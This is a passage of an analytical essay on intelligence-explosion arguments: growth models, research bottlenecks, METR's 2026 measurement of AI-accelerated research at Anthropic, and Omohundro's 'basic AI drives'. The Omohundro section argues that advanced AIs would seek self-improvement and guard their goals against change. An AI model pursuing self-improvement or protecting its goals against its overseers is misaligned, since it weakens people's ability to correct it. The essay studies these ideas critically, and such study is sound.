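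In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work return 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 raises the next return to about 6.000003. He doubts that returns are this poor, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The argument also concerns progress up to human intelligence, while G3 is about progress beyond it.

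### A growth model

Economists have an equation for research in which ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham and colleagues both start from a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that sets the units of time, it reads:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do.
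- R is research effort, in human researchers or their machine equivalents.
- λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

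The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain why an r of 1 is the dividing line between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and 2 of those are reinvested, so input grows by 1%. Once input has reached 400, another 1% takes 4 units. Reinvesting the same tenth of output supplies exactly 4 only if output has doubled to 40. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled and slows down if it has less than doubled.

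With human researchers, R does not depend on A, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI supplies the research effort, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. R then rises with A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r is above 1.

Take β = 1 and a first doubling that lasts 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one:

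| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20 years |

At r = 1.2 the doublings keep getting shorter, and the formula reaches infinity in less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth like this, which becomes infinite in finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so r must fall before then. At r = 0.8 growth slows from the start, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 20 years. An r below 1 therefore rules out sustained acceleration, but machines could still become very capable.

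The pace of progress also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Davidson and colleagues treat the initial speed-up from automating research as separate from any later acceleration. If millions of AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month, a thousandfold gain would take ten months at r = 1, with no acceleration. A defender who expects years of progress in months may therefore be relying mostly on the initial speed-up.

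(Setting β at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it means that λ has to be 1.2 for r to be 1.2. Tadepalli does not allow λ to exceed 1. With λ = 1, an r of 1.2 requires β to be about 0.83, and the doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months.)

Recalcitrance can also be translated into r if we treat intelligence as A and set λ to 1. Constant recalcitrance means an r of exactly 1, and Benthall's rising recalcitrance means an r of 0.5. Bostrom's 1/I corresponds to β = 0, where ideas never get harder to find and r has no upper limit. But growth would still accelerate at r = 1.2, where recalcitrance falls by only about 11% each time A doubles, compared with half under Bostrom's assumption. Refuting that assumption therefore doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion.

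### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that discoveries take longer to make as the easy ones run out, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond that is never restocked. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. In developed countries, agricultural research spending rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, because it comes from the problem itself and has little to do with who works on it.

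His most relevant example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom had used a similar trend to support the 1/I assumption, supposing that the effort behind it was roughly constant. But the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the same pace in 2014 as in 1971, so Bostrom's supposition was wrong and his case for 1/I fails.

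Defenders of the explosion can accept all these figures, because any β above zero means that ideas get harder to find. They need improvements to outpace the growing difficulty, as happened with chips. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Davidson and colleagues report the same figure for chip technology in recent decades, or about 3 if human thinking makes up 60% of the research input. Chip progress did not become explosive, because people did the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip engineers.

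Software is a closer call. Tadepalli sets his own estimate of r beside earlier ones, including those of Davidson and Houlden, of Ho and Whitfill, and of Erdil and colleagues:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
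| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli calculates his figure by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff at leading AI companies. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, that is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Published evidence is also consistent with efficiency growth as low as 1.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.5, or as high as 7.5-fold, which would make it about 2.3.

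The best-known case for a software-only explosion is a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI which automates AI research could set off accelerating progress even with no additional chips. According to Davidson and colleagues, the report gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r today, after allowing for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli lists a higher range for the same report, 1 to 4, based on doubling times and the growth of inputs. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles.

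Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this does not refute G3. Most central estimates for software are slightly above 1, but their ranges extend well below it.

### Exponential computing, linear results

Intelligence may not rise in proportion to computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags behind computing in this way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially.

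How bad this is depends on the scale. The Elo rating used for chess and Go is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders to propose measures that show exponential improvement, and these odds are one, though they are not a measure of general intelligence.

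The growth model is a better reply, because A does not have to measure intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter. Davidson and colleagues extend this to gains in quality by counting any improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

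But large numbers of mediocre researchers may never do what one excellent researcher can. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If he is right, doubling the number of copies doesn't always help as much as the equation implies, and software efficiency could keep rising while the hardest research problems stayed unsolved.

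### The part that does not speed up

Research has many parts, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the other tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, so a ten-hour job still takes at least an hour. Chip factories, mines and power stations all take time to build, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all such obstacles will be overcome.

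Tadepalli accepts this reasoning but lets the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrink over time. In his model, an explosion requires efficiency to improve on the tasks AI can already do, and AI to keep taking over tasks that only humans could do before. AI never takes over all of them, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough, because halving that share raises the limit on total research about sixfold under his central assumptions.

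His estimate of the returns on taking over new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but his estimate for efficiency is only 1.07. He drew all the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from noisy historical data and the model could be wrong. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training AI models and running experiments.

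That omission matters because AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. A million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, to measure how well thinking can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers who can run few experiments can make up for it by designing them better. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve.

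The result depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily thinking can substitute for computing power. If the two have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and AI multiplies the thinking by a million while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises about 250,000-fold at σ = 2 but less than doubles at σ = 0.5.

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

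Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so companies that could easily replace researchers with computing power should have shifted strongly towards it. They did, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. But the leading models also grew enormously, so an experiment close to their scale needed far more computing power than before. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

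The data cannot settle which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing for most of them, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using a fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

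Defenders can reply that better researchers would learn more from small experiments. This reply works only if the researchers keep getting better at doing so. A one-off gain, such as learning to draw the same conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size, would raise the limit on progress only once.

Proponents can also reply that AI would help make more chips. Davidson and colleagues think acceleration is about 75% likely if AI improves chip designs as well as software, and about 90% likely if robots also build the chips. This might get past the bottleneck, but it would mean waiting for factories, so it supports the claim that progress would accelerate more than it supports the forecast of years of progress within months.

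### Data that nobody has collected

Benthall had a different bottleneck in mind. He argues that becoming more intelligent means, in part, becoming better at prediction, and he asks how a machine could improve its own predictions. He models it as an ideal statistical reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and then revises it as data arrive. Such a machine could improve in four ways:

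- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way of choosing them.
- It could get better data, to which he sets no limit, but it would have to go out into the world to collect them.

Benthall concludes that rewriting its own code would not take a machine far enough for an explosion, and that its progress would depend on hardware and data. But we can't judge how much a limit on accuracy or speed would restrict self-improvement unless we know how close machines are to it. A system that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows could still improve a great deal. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. His point about data holds up best, because a machine cannot learn facts that nobody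 has recorded by reasoning alone.

Tom Reed, who also wrote *The Goodhart Singularity*, raised the same worry in 2026 in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing or running a computing cluster the size of a small city. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, gathering enough data to begin would take months, and the first attempt to use the data would fail. He expects such delays to stretch the take-off by several years.

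Tom Davidson replies in the same article that AI could learn to learn from much less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, far less than the company Waymo needed for its driverless cars, so more efficient learning is possible. He expects AI researchers to find such a method quickly, and an AI that had mastered it could move from one field to another without starting again. In mathematics and coding, AI can also make its own data, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. It can write many problems and train on the solutions that pass the check.

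That works less well where no easy check exists. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews current systems that try to improve themselves and finds that most soon stop making progress. Without outside feedback, the systems often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also lose variety with each generation, a process called model collapse. These findings concern present methods, and Davidson's case depends on AI discovering better ones. Reed thinks an automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new methods.

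If Reed is right about the delays, an explosion within months is unlikely. But Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so a few extra years would not affect his argument.

### Physical limits

Thorstad argues that any route to better machine intelligence will eventually meet limits like those facing chipmakers. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

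Everyone in the dispute can accept that growth eventually levels off. Davidson and colleagues say that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which steepens and then flattens out. The intelligence-explosion argument needs only enough room for improvement before the curve flattens. Limits on transistors also do not show how much more work better software could get out of existing chips.

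Both sides use human population as an example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues cite this as a case of r above 1. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated this kind of growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion. The two uses are compatible, because population growth accelerated for almost two thousand years and then stopped accelerating. The increase from 200 million to 6.4 billion was 32-fold, well short of the hundredfold or thousandfold increase in intelligence that writers on the explosion often have in mind.

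### Whether the premise is circular

If AI supplies the research effort, the equation implies that growth accelerates whenever r is above 1. This part of the growth argument is true by definition, but whether growth would accelerate in practice depends on the actual value of r. Researchers estimate r from records of human research, without assuming that an explosion will happen, and the estimate can be above or below 1. For computer chess, it was below 1. G3 is therefore a factual claim about how large r is and how long it stays above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

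Careless wording can still make the premise circular. Davidson and colleagues define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would, so saying that research effort will double whenever software doubles only repeats the definition. The factual question is how much work the next doubling takes. A defender could also protect the premise from refutation by calling every shortage of chips or data a defeater. Chalmers avoided using the word that broadly because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

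Thorstad's objection about the burden of proof is fairest when applied to how long the acceleration would last. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that until defenders supply it we should think an explosion very unlikely. It is not that extraordinary to claim that software progress would accelerate at first, since most central estimates of r are already slightly above 1. The more extraordinary claim is that it would keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Every estimate of r comes from research that people did on past systems, and none shows what r will be after ten more doublings.

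More evidence would help with the first of these claims. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest progress in software efficiency, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of that progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

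## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

The estimates of r so far come from research that people did themselves. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI already does part of the research. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research there and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

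METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI. This is some support for G2, the premise that better designers of AI systems build still better designers. Supporting G3 would take more evidence, because a company can double its pace once and then slow down again, while in an explosion each round of progress takes less time than the one before.

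### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was about to end it. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, along with records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, though the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

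Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The headline figure of about 2 is a judgement that most of the METR staff on the project reached after weighing the index against everything else they had seen. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The figure covers only well-specified tasks, and the team still disagreed. They had initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably to produce one.

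METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that these would soon play a larger role. Because people still run the research, it is not yet recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which excludes human researchers.

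METR also looked for the bottlenecks that sceptics expect, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is modest, because a shortage can slow progress a good deal without preventing it. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment.

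### How solid is the factor of two?

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check most of the evidence. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed the majority of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

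Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

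METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. In this study, METR relied on Anthropic for more than documents, since the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with it also collected data and did some of the analysis. Such reliance is hard to avoid when the evidence is inside a company, but calling the study "independent" makes it sound more like an audit than it was.

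The size of the speed-up also varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. One possible reason is that the baseline was slow, since METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. The recent trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a more typical earlier rate were 20, the speed-up would be only 1.45.

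The index's tasks are also easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at work that has no clear right answer. This may matter less for a feedback loop than it seems. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's own, which responds more to progress in advanced mathematics. He thinks coding and agentic skills matter more for starting a loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely.

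But "twice as fast" also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down. If points near the top were easier to gain, steady real improvement would look like acceleration, which is Chalmers's rescaling problem again.

METR also lists reasons it may have erred in the other direction. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' real-world effects were growing.

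### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's Claude Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, previously the company's largest. If Mythos were a large one-time jump, a line through the scores before and after it would look steeper even if progress were equally fast before and after the jump. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that this happened.

The case is weaker when the unreleased models are included. METR had scores for three of these models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported in its Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR's adds the newer models.

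dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways. One version has a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and it fits the data quite well. So some acceleration remains even after the jump, but less than 1.9. The post also points out that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

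The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for G3 because a jump happens once. If Anthropic gained from moving to a larger model, it would need a still larger one to gain in the same way again, and that takes computing power. If better models were making the researchers faster, we would expect a steeper slope, but a slope that steepens once and then stays constant is still not an explosion.

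### Faster engineers, faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using the Mythos 5 model had reported half that figure a few months earlier.

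METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

It is also unclear what the employees meant by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of this kind. Under that definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

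Code output is easier to count, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says the real gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller. Even if all the code were good, coding is only part of the job. If an engineer spends half the day coding, doing that half eight times faster makes the whole day's work about 1.8 times faster. Any time spent waiting for experiments to finish reduces the gain further.

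If AI had greatly sped up some parts of research and left others alone, one would expect a company's staff to feel many times more productive while its models improved only twice as fast.

### Tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Many forecasters rely on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam compares such charts with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations implied, so the gap is widening.

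He attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which selects for tidy problems. This is a good reason not to read a doubled pace on Anthropic's index as a doubled pace in everything. It does not refute METR's estimate, which METR limits to well-specified tasks. Naam also says that he uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published any in the same detail. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast on tests while OpenAI's improve slowly at messy work.

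If both are true, the growth argument has a problem, because designing AI systems includes a lot of messy work, such as deciding which idea deserves the computing power or noticing that a promising result is a mistake. If AI rapidly improved only at the tidy parts, people would still have to do the rest, and the pace of research would increasingly depend on how fast they work.

Better tests would help, but they are becoming harder to make. On 20 November, another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The team concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. This makes an explosion harder to detect early, because the measurements become less precise just as small changes in the pace of improvement start to matter.

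### What a doubled pace implies about r

The doubled pace could be an initial speed-up, which Davidson and colleagues treat as separate from any later acceleration. The pace after that depends on r.

Suppose that software efficiency used to double once a year and that AI has cut this to six months. Suppose also that AI supplies the research effort from then on, with chips fixed and β equal to 1. The next few doublings would take:

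| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 |

Only the top row is an intelligence explosion by the definition that Cunningham and colleagues proposed before METR's study appeared. But the three cases differ little after one year. Efficiency has doubled about 2.2 times in the top row, twice in the middle row and 1.9 times in the bottom row, compared with once a year before AI. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

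The index measures models, which improve through larger training runs as well as better software. Suppose that half of the index's earlier growth came from extra computing power, and that this part has continued at the same rate. For the total growth rate to rise from 1 to 1.9, the software part must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8-fold speed-up. If METR is right that compute growth did not accelerate, software research may therefore have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9. Even this larger speed-up would not show whether the next doubling will be shorter.

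Even a run of shorter and shorter doublings wouldn't establish that r is above 1 while AI is still taking over tasks from people. If AI does half of the research in almost no time, the whole process goes twice as fast. If it does three-quarters, the process goes four times as fast, and at seven-eighths, eight times. So progress could speed up several times in a row because people were handing over more of the work, even if r were below 1. In Tadepalli's model, this handover is a real part of an explosion, but it isn't enough without good returns on the tasks that AI already does.

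For the same reason, a year without further acceleration would not show that r is below 1. The condition on r applies to a loop in which AI supplies the research effort, but people still supply much of it at Anthropic.

### Evidence that could separate the cases

The most direct evidence would be a longer series of measurements. In the table, the fifth doubling takes 3.4 months if r is 1.2 and 10.4 months if r is 0.8, a difference that would show up even in a rough index. That doubling begins after about 20 months in the faster case and 30 in the slower one. Analysts would also need to avoid choosing a curve just because it fits past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which climbs towards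 infinity at a definite date, like the top row of the table.

They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can make progress faster without starting a loop. The evidence would favour G3 if a hyperbola kept predicting new models better than a line with one or two bends, especially if no new method explained the bends.

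Waiting is not the only option, because analysts can also calculate r by dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of cumulative research effort. Take a company that has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work and whose software efficiency then doubles twice in a year:

- If its staff and AI systems did the equivalent of another 100 researcher-years, effort doubled once and r is 2.
- If they did the equivalent of 300, effort doubled twice and r is 1.
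- If they did the equivalent of 700, effort doubled three times and r is about 0.67.

The pace is the same in each case, so the more productive AI has really made the employees, the more effort went into the same doubled pace, and the lower r must be. The twelvefold gain they report, if it were accurate, would therefore make the returns to research look worse, even though it could be cited as a sign of an approaching explosion.

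METR saw much of the data such a calculation requires, including historical algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic could perhaps publish these as totals relative to a starting year, without describing the methods behind them. Converting AI work into researcher-years would be the hard part, because it requires a better measure of productivity than an informal poll.

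Anthropic could get even more convincing evidence by giving its newest model to some research teams a few months before others and comparing their progress. This would replace the guess of 80% with a measurement of the model's contribution. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether each one speeds up research more or less than the last.

### Forecasts and warning thresholds

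According to thezvi, METR's study persuaded many people to expect full automation of AI research sooner. He says that the current speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, and that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He changed his own forecast only slightly because he had expected something similar, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

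These are mostly forecasts about G1, whether machines will match people at designing AI systems. They estimate when AI research might be fully automated, but not whether r will be above 1 after that. If the AI industry automated all its research in 2027 and r were 0.8, software progress would jump and then gradually slow.

Anthropic's safety policy instead bases its warning threshold on how much research has already sped up. In its public risk report in August, the company described the boost from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

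METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

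A threshold like this makes sense whether or not an explosion follows. If progress stays at twice its old pace, people who test models and write rules for them have six months to deal with changes that used to take a year. This would happen almost as soon with an r of 0.8 as with an r of 1.2.

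## Whether the argument needs a perfectly rational machine

Much of the older writing about the intelligence explosion describes a machine that decides for itself to become more intelligent, whereas at Anthropic people decide which models to train. That writing assumes the machine is perfectly rational in order to predict its decisions. Critics object that no real machine could be perfectly rational, so the predictions don't apply to the machines people will build. Some add that a perfectly rational machine would refuse to start an explosion, because its more intelligent successor might not share its goals.

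### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the assumption in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would work to improve themselves, and so become close to expected-utility maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value, measured on one fixed scale. For example, a delivery robot that values only delivered parcels would choose a route with a 90% chance of delivering 10 parcels and a 10% chance of delivering none over a route that delivers 8 for certain, because the first route delivers 9 on average.

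In a talk based on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He doesn't mind whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. The argument then runs:

1. A better algorithm helps a system with everything it does afterwards, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself.
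2. A change that subtly altered its goal would make it behave badly, by its present goal, for the rest of its existence. It therefore has a reason to study itself closely and make its goal explicit before changing anything.
3. Goals conflict. A robot that values both chess and draughts has to choose which to play, so it needs a utility function, which puts a number on how desirable each outcome is.
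4. Unless a system acts as if it were maximising expected utility, others can exploit it. It can lose resources and get nothing in return, by its own values.
5. A system that examines its own design will therefore remove these weaknesses, and in the limit it will behave as a rational economic agent.

Markets and evolution also select against irrational behaviour, but Omohundro points out that they act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A machine that redesigns itself could also remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

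### The money pump

Step 4 is a coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules can be led into sure losses, so capable agents will obey the rules. The usual example is an agent whose preferences run in a circle. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay 1 coin for any swap it prefers. Suppose it starts with B and 10 coins, and a trader offers it three swaps:

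| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | 9 |
| Second | A | C | 8 |
| Third | C | B | 7 |

The agent now has B again and is 3 coins poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out. Omohundro gives a version without a trader, in which someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy.

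But this works only on an agent that considers each swap in isolation. Suppose the agent also refuses anything it likes less than an option it has already given up. It still pays a coin to swap B for A. When the trader offers C, the agent refuses, because it has given up B and prefers B to C. It has paid one coin for something it preferred, and the trader can't make any more money from it, even though its preferences are still circular.

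The same rule protects an agent whose preferences have gaps. A student might have no preference between a career in law and a career in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £1,000 to its offer. The student is not indifferent, because someone who valued the two careers exactly equally would choose law once the £1,000 was added. An agent with preferences like the student's, but without the rule, could swap the better-paid law job for the music job, then swap the music job for the original law job. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it £1,000 worse off than when it started. An agent with the rule would refuse the second swap and keep the music job.

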